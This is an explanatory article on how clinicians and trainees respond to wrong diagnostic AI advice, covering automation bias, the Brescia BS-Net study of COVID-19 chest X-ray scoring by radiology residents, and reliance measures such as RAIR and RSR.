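# How clinicians and trainees respond to wrong AI advice in diagnosis

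## What does resilience to wrong AI advice mean?

Diagnostic artificial intelligence (AI) is software that takes a medical image, a patient's record or a written case description and produces a finding, a risk estimate or a diagnosis. In most uses, a clinician still makes the decision. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) calls the clinician the "final filter" for the software's output, and warns that people do not always review such output well. Because diagnostic software makes mistakes, much of the safety of this arrangement depends on clinicians' resilience to wrong advice. A clinician is resilient when they keep or reach a correct judgement even though the AI's advice on the case is wrong.

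"Resilience" does not yet have a settled meaning in this research. Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025), in *Upskilling or deskilling?*, a study from Brescia in Italy, use it for the ability of radiology residents (qualified doctors in specialist training) to overcome AI errors. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, use it in much the same sense for residents in Ankara. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, call the opposite, a propensity to follow incorrect advice, "clinical susceptibility". Researchers pay special attention to residents because residents have less experience to weigh against a confident suggestion. Residents are also still learning the skill they need to check AI advice, and some researchers fear deskilling, the loss of a skill through reliance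 on a tool that performs it.

### The forms advice takes

A clinician may meet AI advice as any of the following:

- A score. BS-Net, the software in the Brescia study, grades lung damage from COVID-19 on a chest X-ray from 0 to 3 in each of six regions, which gives a total between 0 and 18.
- A category. A mammography tool may propose "BI-RADS 2", a benign grade on the standard five-step scale of suspicion, for an image that the radiologist was inclined to put at 4.
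- A marked region. Transpara, a commercial mammography product, puts a diamond over suspicious calcifications and a circle over suspicious soft tissue, according to *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*.
- A risk percentage. The residents in Ankara read a line of the form "AI estimated malignancy risk: XX%".
- A written diagnosis. A language model such as GPT-4, given a description of a patient with chest pain, may produce a paragraph that names a blood clot in the lung as the likeliest cause and argues for it.

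Products mix these forms. Transpara also scores each examination from 1 to 98 and classifies it as low, intermediate or elevated risk, and BS-Net shows a confidence level with each regional score.

What counts as an error depends on the form of the advice. A score, percentage or ordered category can be wrong by a little or a lot. The size of an error is harder to state when the software marks regions of an image. It may mark something harmless, or it may leave a tumour unmarked, so that the clinician sees nothing that looks like advice. Some forms of advice are probably also easier to check than others. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that a reader can check a flagged region by looking at it, whereas checking a fluent written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as working one out independently. Sánchez offers this as a hypothesis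 to explain why AI has helped more with images than with open-ended diagnosis, but none of the trials in the review tested it.

### Right or wrong, followed or rejected

On a single case the advice is right or wrong, and the clinician follows it or rejects it. That gives four outcomes.

| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
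| Advice is wrong | Overreliance | Resilience, if the final judgement is correct |

Reliance is how much the advice determines the final decision. Overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. Underreliance can do as much harm as overreliance. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis and whose patient may die as a result.

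The condition in the last cell matters because a clinician who rejects a wrong diagnosis of pneumonia and then makes an equally wrong diagnosis of heart failure has avoided overreliance, but the patient is no better off. The cells are also less distinct when the AI's advice is a score, because a resident can move halfway towards a wrong number.

A larger problem is that the four-way table leaves out what the clinician thought before seeing the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, lists all eight combinations of first judgement, advice and final decision. Suppose a resident reads an X-ray as normal, the AI output is also "normal", and both are wrong. The four-way table counts this as overreliance, although the advice may have changed nothing. Similarly, a clinician who agrees with a correct output may have reached the answer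 alone. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes this objection to studies that treat agreement as reliance. To measure how much damage wrong advice did, a researcher needs an unaided baseline, which is how well the same clinicians do on the same or comparable cases without AI. The formal measures of reliance are attempts to include that comparison.

Reliance is also different from trust. Trust is an attitude, usually measured by questionnaire, while reliance is behaviour, and the two don't always match. In a study by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists rated advice as poorer when it was labelled as coming from an AI, but the advice affected their diagnoses no less. A clinician's stated scepticism about AI is therefore weak evidence that they will resist wrong advice.

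### Automation bias

Overreliance describes what happened on a case, and automation bias is one explanation of why. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice, or on the absence of an automated alert, instead of checking for oneself.

The idea comes from aviation. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) traces the phrase to a study by Mosier and colleagues of pilots in a simulated flight. Later experiments found the same errors among students doing simplified monitoring tasks. *Automation*, Skitka's report on that later work to NASA's Ames Research Center, distinguishes two kinds of error. An error of omission occurs when people fail to notice a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it. For example, a pilot might overlook a failing engine because no warning came on. An error of commission occurs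 when people follow an automated directive without checking it against other information, or despite contradictory information. A pilot might, for instance, shut down a healthy engine because of a false warning.

Research on clinical decision support, the software that issues alerts and recommendations to clinicians, adopted the terms "omission error" and "commission error". *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) applies them to software that warns of dangerous prescriptions. A doctor makes an omission error by prescribing a harmful combination of drugs when no alert appears, and a commission error by withholding a safe medicine when a false alert appears. Withholding a medicine counts as a commission error because the doctor is acting on a false alert. In mammography, the corresponding errors are missing a cancer that the software left unmarked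 and recalling a healthy woman because of a false mark.

Most clinical work treats omission and commission errors as two forms of automation bias. Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, propose keeping that term for cases in which the software gives active advice, and using "AI omission trust" for the habit of reading the absence of an alert as reassurance. Their example is an AI that detects 95% of lung nodules on chest X-rays. A department may require its radiologists to record their own opinion before they open any AI finding, but when the software finds nothing, there is no finding to open and the rule does not apply. They argue that such misses are also harder to trace, since the incident record shows only that a radiologist overlooked a nodule. This seems right, but whether the safeguard fails depends on how the department writes its rule. If radiologists had to record an opinion on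 every image before learning whether the software had flagged anything, the rule would also cover the images it did not flag.

Alberdi and colleagues instead object that words like "overreliance" and "complacency" suggest a lazy operator. In their case study of software that prompts radiologists to look at areas of a mammogram, some readers made more errors on some cases with the prompts. This could happen even to readers who said they mistrusted the tool. Several mechanisms could produce the effect without excessive trust. False prompts take time to dismiss, which leaves less time for searching the rest of the image. Readers may also come to want stronger signs of cancer before recalling a woman if the software has marked nothing. These explanations are conjectures, but they matter for choosing remedies, because telling people to be more vigilant would do little to help a reader who has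 run out of time.

Part of what studies report as automation bias may be the ordinary influence of someone else's opinion. In the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, wrong advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by about as much when it was labelled as coming from an experienced radiologist as when it was labelled as coming from an AI.

### Three meanings of "threshold"

Discussions of how much AI error is acceptable use the word "threshold" for three different quantities.

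Wrong AI advice can be judged by the size of the error on a single case. In the Brescia study, five expert radiologists agreed on an acceptability threshold of 2 points between the AI's total score and the reference score, on a scale from 0 to 18. If a patient's reference score is 8, an AI score of 9 is within the threshold and a score of 13 is outside it. The threshold applies to a single X-ray and doesn't measure how often the software is wrong.

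Another quantity is the model's error rate, the share of cases it gets wrong. Sánchez describes a mammography experiment in which the suggested category was wrong in 12 of 40 test cases (30%), far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. A survey that asks doctors how often an AI may be wrong before they would refuse to use it measures the error rate they tolerate.

The remaining meaning is the accuracy that a regulator, hospital or developer requires before anyone uses the model. Sánchez's review includes a trial of a system that screens people with diabetes for eye disease. The system had a sensitivity of 87.2% (the share of people with the disease whom it detected) and a specificity of 90.7% (the share of people without the disease whom it cleared), which met targets agreed in advance for the US Food and Drug Administration. Unlike a tolerated error rate, a required accuracy usually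 sets separate limits for missed disease and false alarms, and it applies whether or not individual clinicians find it reasonable.

A tool's error rate and the size of its errors can diverge widely. Suppose one tool scores 99 X-rays exactly right and is 8 points out on the hundredth, while a second is 2 points out on all hundred. By the Brescia criterion, the second tool never makes an unacceptable error, although its average error is 2 points, against 0.08 for the first. The first tool has an error rate of 1%, but its one error is the kind a clinician must catch. The error rate also depends on the acceptability threshold. If experts tolerated a deviation of only 1 point, the second tool would be wrong on every case. A finding that residents resist large errors therefore doesn't show what error rate they would tolerate, and neither figure is enough to decide whether a hospital should install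 the software.

### Rejecting a suggestion without rejecting the tool

A clinician can overrule the AI on one patient and consult it on the next. The Brescia residents, whom the study describes as resilient to large errors, still rated their willingness to use the tool again at an average of 5.9 out of 7. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues asked residents to rate their confidence in each risk estimate separately, and the senior residents' median rating was 5 out of 5 for correct estimates and 1 for misleading ones. Their confidence varied from case to case, as appropriate reliance requires.

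Algorithm aversion means avoiding an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it outperforms people. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, reports studies in which clinicians' trust fell sharply after they saw the software make errors, even though it was performing within its expected range.

Distrusting all AI advice would prevent overreliance, but it would also discard the correct advice. Suppose an AI is right on 90 of 100 cases, a clinician alone is right on 80, and their mistakes are independent. The clinician would get 80 cases right by ignoring the AI and 90 by always following it. A clinician who could always tell good advice from bad would get 98, because the clinician's own judgement is right on 8 of the AI's 10 errors. A sceptical clinician who could not tell them apart might reject half of the AI's suggestions at random whenever the two disagreed.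 Compared with always following the AI, this gains 4 of those 8 cases but loses 9 of the 18 in which only the AI was right, for a total of 85. In practice, some cases are hard for both, so their mistakes are not independent and the gap between always following the AI and perfect discernment is usually smaller.

Studies show that people who distrust automated advice can lose measurable benefits. In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of breast screening that Sánchez reviews, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading. Skitka's participants with an automated aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, against 0.18 for people without an aid, but they responded correctly to more of the 100 events overall (88.7 against 83.7). In the simulated prescribing task that Lyell and colleagues gave to medical students, correct alerts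 cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%. On those figures, switching the software off would reduce total errors only if it were wrong in more than about two scenarios out of five. That calculation assumes that students respond to alerts in the same way however often the software fails, and it counts a trivial mistake the same as a lethal one.

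## What did the study of radiology residents in Brescia find?

In spring 2020 Spedali Civili, a large hospital in Brescia, went through one of the worst early peaks of COVID-19 in Italy. Its radiologists introduced a severity score for chest X-rays, and a team from the hospital and the local university then trained an AI to assign it. Savardi and colleagues used that AI in a pilot study with eight residents to test whether it improved the residents' scoring and how they responded when it was wrong. The study did not follow the residents over time, so it could not measure any loss of skill, although its title mentions deskilling. Savardi, Signoroni and three of their co-authors had helped develop the AI they were testing, though Savardi and colleagues declare no competing interests.

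### The Brixia score

The residents had to grade how badly COVID-19 had damaged a patient's lungs, not decide whether the patient had the disease. Radiologists in Brescia designed the Brixia score for this because very ill patients often needed an X-ray every day, and a different radiologist might read each one. A shared scale made it easier to compare X-rays from different days.

To assign the score, a radiologist divides each lung into an upper, a middle and a lower zone and grades each of the six zones from 0 to 3. BrixIA, the project's website, defines the grades as follows:

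- 0: no abnormality.
- 1: interstitial infiltrates, which are abnormal shadows from the tissue around the air sacs.
- 2: interstitial and alveolar infiltrates (the latter come from the air sacs themselves), with the interstitial ones dominant.
- 3: interstitial and alveolar infiltrates, with the alveolar ones dominant.

The six grades add up to the total score. Maroldi, Rondi and colleagues (2020) found in *Which role for chest x-ray score in predicting the outcome in COVID-19* that the score correlates strongly with disease severity and patient outcomes.

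The score still leaves a lot to judgement, because a single zone can contain several kinds of damage and the radiologist has to give the whole zone one grade. In *BS-Net*, Signoroni, Savardi and colleagues (2020) had five radiologists score the same 150 X-rays. On average, two radiologists' totals for the same X-ray differed by 2.6 points.

### BS-Net

Signoroni and colleagues trained a neural network, BS-Net, to predict the Brixia score. They used almost 5,000 X-rays from a single month at the hospital and the scores that the radiologists on duty had recorded. The network finds the lungs in the image, then rotates and rescales them to a standard position. It divides them into the six zones and estimates the probability of each of the four grades for each zone. The confidence level that the user sees next to each grade comes from these probabilities.

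The software also produces an "explainability map" by blanking out small patches of the X-ray one at a time and recording how much the predicted grades change. Patches that change the grades a lot when blanked out appear in colour on the map.

On the 150 X-rays that five radiologists had scored, BS-Net's total differed from their consensus by 1.79 points on average. Signoroni and colleagues conclude that it outperforms individual radiologists, because pairs of radiologists differed by much more, 2.6 points. This comparison somewhat overstates BS-Net's advantage, because the gap between two people includes the errors of both, while a consensus cancels out some individual errors. In a fairer comparison, BS-Net differed from the radiologist who originally reported each X-ray by 1.85 points, which is still less than the usual gap between two radiologists.

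The figures in the residents' study suggest a narrower lead for BS-Net, or none. Savardi and colleagues give the five radiologists' average error against the consensus as 1.60, 1.74 and 1.82 points in three equal groups of X-rays, or about 1.72 overall, which is slightly lower than BS-Net's. But the radiologists had an advantage because their own scores went into the consensus. BS-Net seems to score about as well as a radiologist, and it may do better.

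Some of BS-Net's mistakes have causes that a person can see. In one example from Signoroni and colleagues, a patient's air-filled colon had pushed up the diaphragm, and the model treated part of the colon as lung and graded that area wrongly.

### How the study worked

Four of the residents were in their first year of training and four in their third. Before the test, the researchers introduced them to the AI and showed them examples of its output. Each resident then scored 150 X-rays, 50 in each of three conditions:

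- No AI. The resident saw only the X-ray.
- AI on request. The resident saw the X-ray and could click a button to open BS-Net's six grades, its confidence levels and the map.
- AI always shown. All of this information appeared beside the X-ray from the start.

The researchers randomly divided the 150 X-rays that had a consensus score into three fixed sets, balanced for patients' age and sex, disease severity and the size of the radiologists' errors. All eight residents therefore scored the same 50 images in a given condition, and no image appeared in more than one condition.

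| | No AI | AI on request | AI always shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average consensus score of the X-rays (0–18) | 6.48 | 7.36 | 7.66 |
| Average error of the five radiologists | 1.60 | 1.74 | 1.82 |
| Agreement among residents (ICC) | 0.665 | 0.788 | 0.813 |
| 95% interval for the agreement | 0.57 to 0.76 | 0.71 to 0.86 | 0.74 to 0.87 |
| Residents' average error where BS-Net was more than 3 points out | Not reported | 2.88 | 2.75 |

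The sets of X-rays were well balanced, but not perfectly. Those in the no-AI set showed slightly milder disease, and the radiologists had made slightly smaller errors on them. If this had any effect, it would have made the AI look less helpful than it was. The order of the conditions could have made the AI look more helpful than it was. Savardi and colleagues do not report the order, but if the residents began without AI, some of their later improvement may have come from practice.

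The reference score for each zone was the grade that most of the five radiologists chose, with seniority deciding ties. Savardi and colleagues describe all five as board-certified, but Signoroni and colleagues, who put the consensus together, describe one as a second-year resident. One vote in five therefore came from someone at about the same stage as the participants. Majority voting limits how much this could distort the scores, but the reference is a little less expert than Savardi and colleagues suggest.

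The wrong advice came from BS-Net's own mistakes, not errors planted by the researchers, so it was the kind a resident would meet at work. But this meant the researchers could not control how many large errors there were.

### Where the 2-point limit came from

Savardi and colleagues count a case as a "machine failure" when BS-Net's total score is off by more than 2 points. Five radiologists, each with experience of hundreds of cases scored this way, agreed on that threshold for acceptable error and on one of 0.5 points for a single zone.

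The same limits appear in the earlier paper on BS-Net. Signoroni and colleagues had asked experienced radiologists how much error would be clinically acceptable, and they used the answers to judge the software. BS-Net met the limits, with an average error of 0.42 points per zone and 1.79 points on the total. The 2-point limit is thus an expert convention that predates the experiment with residents. A reader who sees only the abstract's statement that residents "were resilient to AI errors above an acceptability threshold" could easily but wrongly think the threshold came from the residents' behavior.

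Savardi and colleagues give two reasons for accepting the 2-point limit. First, the five radiologists' own errors against the consensus averaged just under 2 points. Second, they cite the score's prognostic value and the way clinicians had used it during the first months of the pandemic. Both reasons are sensible, but neither justifies a limit of 2 points rather than, say, 3. The radiologists' average error is also a modest standard, since on many X-rays a radiologist must have erred by more than that.

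Signoroni and colleagues compared these limits with average errors over many X-rays, whereas the residents' study applies the 2-point limit to one X-ray at a time. The 0.5-point limit for a single zone would not work on one X-ray. Grades are whole numbers, so any error in a zone is at least 1 point, and the limit would allow none. The 2-point limit for the total does work, because it allows some errors, such as BS-Net grading two zones one point too high.

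Using the total can also hide AI errors, because errors in different zones can cancel out. Signoroni and colleagues show an X-ray on which BS-Net graded some zones too high and others too low but still got the correct total. That image would count as having no AI error in the residents' study, even though a resident who copied the six grades would have been wrong about how the damage was distributed.

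### Use of the AI, accuracy and agreement

When residents could choose, they opened the AI's advice in 70% of cases (about 280 of the 400 readings in that condition). The paper contradicts itself about which cases these were. In the results section, Savardi and colleagues write that residents asked for help more often with mild to medium disease than with the most severe cases. In the discussion, they write that residents preferred help "particularly for more severe CXRs" (chest X-rays). The statement in the results is probably correct, because it directly describes a graph of the data. It also makes sense clinically, because extensive damage in every lung zone leaves less doubt about the score.

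Residents scored more accurately with AI. Their average error against the consensus and the spread of their errors both fell as the amount of AI support increased. The difference between no AI and each AI condition was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

In the on-request condition, error did not differ significantly between the cases where residents opened the advice and those where they did not. In the results, the researchers attribute this to the small number of readings, but in the discussion they take the lack of a correlation as a sign of "careful and context-aware application". The small sample is the better explanation. Even a clear null result would be hard to interpret, because residents chose when to ask for advice and may have asked about the X-rays they found difficult.

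Agreement among the residents also rose. The researchers measured it with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which runs from 0 to 1 and is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the X-rays rather than between the people scoring them. The ICC was 0.665 without AI, 0.788 with AI on request and 0.813 with AI always shown, which is 22% higher than without AI. An ICC tends to be higher when a set of X-rays covers a wider range of severity, and the range was slightly wider in the always-shown set than in the no-AI set. That difference alone would have raised the ICC only from 0.665 to about 0.69, so it explains little of the increase.

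Higher agreement is useful in a hospital where different people read a patient's successive X-rays. But it is poor evidence of good judgement, because eight residents who all copied the same wrong score would agree perfectly. The fall in average error is better evidence that the advice did more good than harm, although it doesn't show what happened when the advice was bad.

Afterwards the residents answered a questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. They gave the AI an average of 5.3 for usefulness and 5 for trust, and a 5 to the statement that the maps helped to build trust. Their main reason for consulting the AI was to get feedback, a category that included curiosity, wanting a second opinion and wanting to compare scores. Fatigue came next. Most looked mainly at the grades and confidence levels, and only one looked mainly at the map. A senior radiologist whom Signoroni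 and colleagues interviewed had expected that experienced colleagues would also rarely stop to study such a map, because they spend only seconds on a chest X-ray.

None of the residents said they wanted to work without AI in clinical practice, and most said they preferred to see its advice after forming their own view of the score. In the always-shown condition, they could form their own view first only by looking away from the panel.

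### What happened when BS-Net was wrong

To study resilience, Savardi and colleagues plotted the size of the residents' errors against the size of BS-Net's on the same X-rays, with separate lines for first-year and third-year residents.

As BS-Net's error grew from the 2-point limit to 3 points, the residents' average error also grew by about a point. Above 3 points, third-year residents' errors hardly grew as BS-Net's did, and first-year residents made smaller errors on the X-rays where BS-Net's were largest. Across all the X-rays with an AI error above 3 points, the residents' error averaged 2.88 points with AI on request and 2.75 with AI always shown.

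Savardi and colleagues interpret this as resilience. They think the residents responded critically to the AI's failures and that training with AI encourages them to do so.

If residents had simply copied BS-Net's total, their errors would have kept rising point for point with its errors, but the slope changed above 3 points and they did not. On the X-rays where BS-Net was off by more than 3 points, the residents' average error was less than 3. So at least some residents, on some X-rays, must have entered a total that differed from the one on the screen or in the panel they could open.

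The abstract's claim is stronger than this. It says the residents were resilient to BS-Net's errors above the acceptability threshold of 2 points, but the lines flatten only above 3. Between 2 and 3 points, BS-Net was already wrong by the experts' standard, and the residents' errors still increased with its errors. The paper's statistical methods do not include a test for a change in slope, so 3 points seems to be where the lines visibly bend, and the true location of the bend is uncertain.

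The steep part of the line on the graph, between 2 and 3, may also depend on a comparison of just two groups of images. Grades are whole numbers, and so is a majority verdict on them. If BS-Net's grades were whole numbers too, as the scale implies, its error on an X-ray could be 2 points or 3 points but nothing in between.

Errors of this size are hard to notice. Two radiologists who score the same X-ray typically differ by 2.6 points, so a resident who sees an AI total 3 points above their own has no strong reason to think the AI is wrong. Following the AI may be reasonable when the difference is this small, because BS-Net scores about as well as a radiologist.

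### Did the residents reach a correct score?

Whether the residents were resilient depends on how good their final scores were. They stopped getting worse, but on the X-rays where BS-Net was more than 3 points out, their average error was still 2.75 to 2.88 points. That is more than the 2 points that the experts would accept, and the study uses the same limit to call BS-Net's output a failure.

The residents' scores may have varied widely around the average. Perhaps half the residents scored such an X-ray almost perfectly while the other half moved most of the way toward BS-Net's score. Savardi and colleagues do not report the share of these readings that fell within 2 points of the consensus, which would have shown directly whether the residents were split.

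The published figures also don't show how much of the residents' error came from the advice, because the residents never scored these X-rays without AI. If they would have been 2 points out unaided, the wrong advice made them worse by almost a point. If they would have been 3.5 points out, seeing BS-Net's output helped them even when it was badly wrong.

This gap affects the slopes too. X-rays that confuse software often confuse people as well, for instance when the image is poor or medical equipment covers part of the lung. Residents' errors could therefore rise with BS-Net's because some images are harder than others, even if the advice had no influence. The graph can't rule this out because it shows only the size of errors, not their direction. If BS-Net scored an X-ray 3 points too high and a resident scored it 3 points too low, the graph would show two errors of 3, although the scores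 were 6 points apart.

The researchers could have rotated the three sets of X-rays, so that some residents scored a given image with AI and others scored it without. This would have supplied the missing comparison with the same number of readings. Instead, all eight residents scored the same images in each condition, which made their agreement simple to measure but left no unaided scores for the images they read with AI.

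Savardi and colleagues could still have made a rough comparison from their data. BS-Net can also score the 50 X-rays in the no-AI set, and it will have been off by more than 3 points on some of them. The residents' errors on those images would show how well they read the kind of X-ray that BS-Net gets badly wrong when they cannot see its output. The paper does not report this figure.

In the on-request condition, residents did not open the advice in 30% of readings. The paper does not give the share for the X-rays that BS-Net got badly wrong, so some of the apparent resilience to wrong advice may come from residents who never saw it. But if wrong advice had done a lot of damage, residents should have made clearly smaller errors in this condition, where they could avoid it. Their average error was slightly larger than in the other condition (2.88 against 2.75). This is only weak evidence that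 the advice did little harm, because the two conditions used different images.

### How many X-rays are behind the slopes?

Savardi and colleagues do not state how many X-rays had an AI error above 3 points, but BS-Net's accuracy figures allow a rough estimate. Its error on the 150 X-rays averaged 1.79 points, with a standard deviation of 1.35. If the errors were roughly normally distributed, between one in ten and one in five would be above 3 points, depending on whether errors came only in whole numbers. That would be about five to nine X-rays in each set of 50.

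Eight residents scored each X-ray, which gives perhaps 40 to 70 readings per condition. But the eight readings of an unusual X-ray are not independent evidence. With so few X-rays, one or two could change the direction of a line fitted separately for each group of four residents.

The downward slope for first-year residents is the result most likely to be an accident of this kind. Taken literally, it means that first-year residents scored better the worse the AI failed, while residents with two more years of training did not. It is hard to see why inexperience would have that effect.

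Another possible explanation is that BS-Net's largest errors fell on X-rays that people find easy. Savardi and colleagues mention collapsed lungs, fluid around the lungs and enlarged hearts as conditions that can cause the AI to make errors. A resident who recognises one of these, or who sees that the software has graded part of the colon, has a specific reason to discard its score. That resilience would be useful, but it would depend on residents being able to see the cause of the error, as well as on the error's size. The paper does not break the results down by condition, so this explanation remains untested.

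BS-Net's confidence levels may also have helped. Most residents paid attention to them, and a low level could prompt a resident to check the grade again. Savardi and colleagues do not report whether confidence was lower on the X-rays that BS-Net got badly wrong. If it was, the residents may have been responding to the low confidence rather than detecting the errors themselves.

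## How is resilience to wrong advice measured?

The Brescia residents gave one score for each X-ray, so their data can't show which of their errors came from BS-Net. A two-step design would have largely solved this problem. In this design, the clinician judges the case without help, then sees the AI's advice and gives a final answer. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* calls this a sequential design, as opposed to a concurrent one, where the advice appears with the case. Psychologists had already used the same procedure, under the name "judge-advisor system", to study how people take advice from each other.

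### What the first answer adds

A researcher who records only a clinician's final answer can't tell whether a clinician who agreed with wrong advice was misled by it or would have been wrong anyway. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, argue that this difference matters for ethics as well as measurement.

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) shows how misleading final answers can be. The researchers recruited 223 dermatologists, mostly through the German professional association. Each rated 24 images of skin lesions on a slider from "definitely benign" to "definitely malignant", before and after seeing the AI's rating. The researchers made the AI wrong on 5 of the images and told participants that it was 80% accurate.

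If every incorrect answer is counted as agreement with incorrect advice, the dermatologists' final answers matched the AI's on 67% of decisions. Their first answers had already matched on 64%, so the 67% doesn't show heavy reliance. When they and the AI disagreed at first, they switched only 11% of the time. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls a figure like the 67% an "agreement fraction" and one like the 11% a "switch fraction". The switch fraction is the better measure of influence, but it counts good and bad switches together.

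### RAIR and RSR

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios that separate switches to a right answer from switches to a wrong one. Both ratios exclude cases where the clinician's first answer and the AI's advice were both right or both wrong, because agreement from the start doesn't show whose judgement the clinician relied on.

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases where the clinician was first wrong and the AI right. It is the share of those cases in which the clinician adopted the right advice.
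- Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the cases where the clinician was first right and the AI wrong. It is the share of those cases in which the clinician kept the right answer.

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a clinician who could always tell good advice from bad would score 1 on each. Schemmer and colleagues doubt that anyone will reach this in practice, because some AI errors follow no pattern that a person could learn to spot.

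These ratios are common but far from universal. In their review, Raees and Papangelis count ten studies that used RAIR, nine that used RSR, and 13 that used a simpler measure of overreliance. Only about five measured whether people were more accurate with advice than without it.

Papers also use different names for the outcomes, as a comparison in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) shows. In the scheme Küper and colleagues use, a clinician who abandons a wrong answer to follow correct advice shows "beneficial overreliance". Most other papers would call this appropriate reliance.

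### Accuracy before and after wrong advice

RSR describes what happens to right answers, but it doesn't show how many right answers there were to begin with. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, therefore treats RAIR and RSR as descriptions of how people use advice, and measures resilience by how well they perform when the advice is wrong. For single decisions, the framework has three quantities, all calculated only on the cases that the AI gets wrong:

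- B− is the share of those cases that the person gets right before seeing the advice.
- CP− is the share they get right after seeing it.
- The change is CP− minus B−. A negative figure means that accuracy fell after the wrong advice.

Suppose a clinician diagnoses 100 cases and then sees wrong advice on each one. Their first answer is right in 60 cases, so their accuracy before the advice (B−) is 60%. After seeing the advice, they keep 45 of those 60 right answers, which gives an RSR of 45/60, or 75%. They also correct 2 of their 40 wrong answers. They are now right in 47 cases, so their accuracy after the advice (CP−) is 47%, a change of −13 points.

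The 2 extra cases, in which the clinician moved from a wrong answer to the right one after wrong advice, count towards CP− but not towards RSR. Such recoveries can happen when there are more than two possible diagnoses. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), for instance, participants chose between a cold, influenza and dengue, so someone who first chose a cold and then saw the AI suggest influenza could still switch to the correct answer, dengue. Recoveries seem to be rare when there are only two options. The dermatologists made 3 in 546 opportunities.

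If the same clinician then sees 100 cases with right advice, is wrong at first on 40, and switches to the right answer on 28 of those, their RAIR is 28/40, or 70%.

Liu applied these measures to four public datasets, including one from the dermatology study. Another came from an experiment by Küper and Krämer in which 244 people matched pictures to art periods. Participants needed no knowledge of art, and 5 of the 24 suggestions were again wrong.

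| | Worked example | Dermatologists | Art judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before wrong advice (B−) | 60% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Right after wrong advice (CP−) | 47% | 43.9% | 34.0% |
| Change, in percentage points | −13 | −7.1 | −17.2 |
| Right answers kept despite wrong advice (RSR) | 75% | 85.1% | 66.6% |
| Right advice adopted after a wrong first answer (RAIR) | 70% | 10.0% | 30.6% |

Wrong advice lowered accuracy in both groups. The 95% confidence intervals for the change were −9.0 to −5.3 points for the dermatologists and −20.2 to −14.3 points for the art group. The groups started from almost the same accuracy, but the dermatologists' accuracy fell less than half as much. Liu treats this difference as descriptive only, because both the people and the tasks differed.

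RSR and RAIR are averaged across participants and are much less reliable for any one person. A dermatologist saw only five wrong suggestions and was right at first in two or three of those cases, so following wrong advice just once could lower their RSR by a third or a half. To test an individual resident this way, a hospital would need many more cases with wrong advice.

### A clinician who rejects everything

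Someone who never changes an answer has an RSR of 100% and a change of zero, and so looks perfectly resilient, but their RAIR is also zero because they never accept right advice. In the worked example, the clinician would get 600 of 1,000 cases right alone. If the AI were wrong on one case in ten, its right advice would add 252 correct answers and its wrong advice would remove 13, for a total of 839, compared with 600 for a clinician who rejected all advice.

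Someone who switched to the AI's answer in a random tenth of disagreements, with no idea who was right, would have an RAIR of 10% and an RSR of 90%. Across all their decisions, the dermatologists adopted right advice in 10.0% of the cases where it would have helped (139 of 1,384) and gave up a right answer in 14.4% of the cases where the advice was wrong (82 of 569). Their high RSR therefore seems to reflect a general reluctance to change their answers more than an ability to recognise the AI's mistakes.

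This comparison is a little unfair because Küper and colleagues counted any slider answer near the middle, from 41 to 60, as incorrect. Dermatologists who went from right to unsure after wrong advice therefore counted as losing a right answer, but those who went from wrong to unsure after right advice did not count as gaining one. The dermatologists moved the slider slightly further towards the AI's rating when its advice was right, so they had some discernment, but not much.

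That second measure, the "weight of advice", suits scores better than a count of right and wrong answers. It is the distance the person moved divided by the distance between their first answer and the advice. If a resident scores an X-ray at 8, sees an AI score of 14 and settles on 11, the weight of advice is 3/6, or 0.5. RSR would not reflect this movement if 8 and 11 both fell within the range that counts as correct. The dermatologists' average was about 0.1, meaning they typically moved about a tenth of the way toward the advice.

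In the art experiment, Liu found that people who did better on the cases with wrong advice tended to do worse on the 19 with right advice (a rank correlation of −0.42). The link was weaker among the dermatologists. Liu recommends that any study of resilience also report performance with right advice, because an interface could otherwise score well merely by discouraging people from using the AI.

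Even together, RAIR and RSR don't show whether advice improves accuracy overall, because neither depends on how often the AI is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to identify fake hotel reviews with an AI that was 86% accurate, but chose the reviews so that half of its suggestions were wrong. Participants who saw the advice without explanations had an RSR of 72% and an RAIR of 30%, and their accuracy fell from 55.5% to 53.9%. With the same RSR and RAIR, but with the AI at its usual accuracy, the advice would have raised their accuracy by roughly 9 points. Experiments often include far more errors than a working tool would make, so that researchers have enough of them to study. A fall in overall accuracy in such an experiment is therefore weak evidence of the tool's effect in a clinic.

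### Hard cases can look like overreliance

Without an unaided baseline, poor performance on the cases that an AI gets wrong is easy to mistake for harm caused by its advice. In the dermatology data, participants' final answers were correct 70% of the time after right advice and 44% of the time after wrong advice, a gap of 26 points. But their first answers, given before they saw the advice, were correct 67% and 51% of the time, so 16 points, more than half of the gap, were already there.

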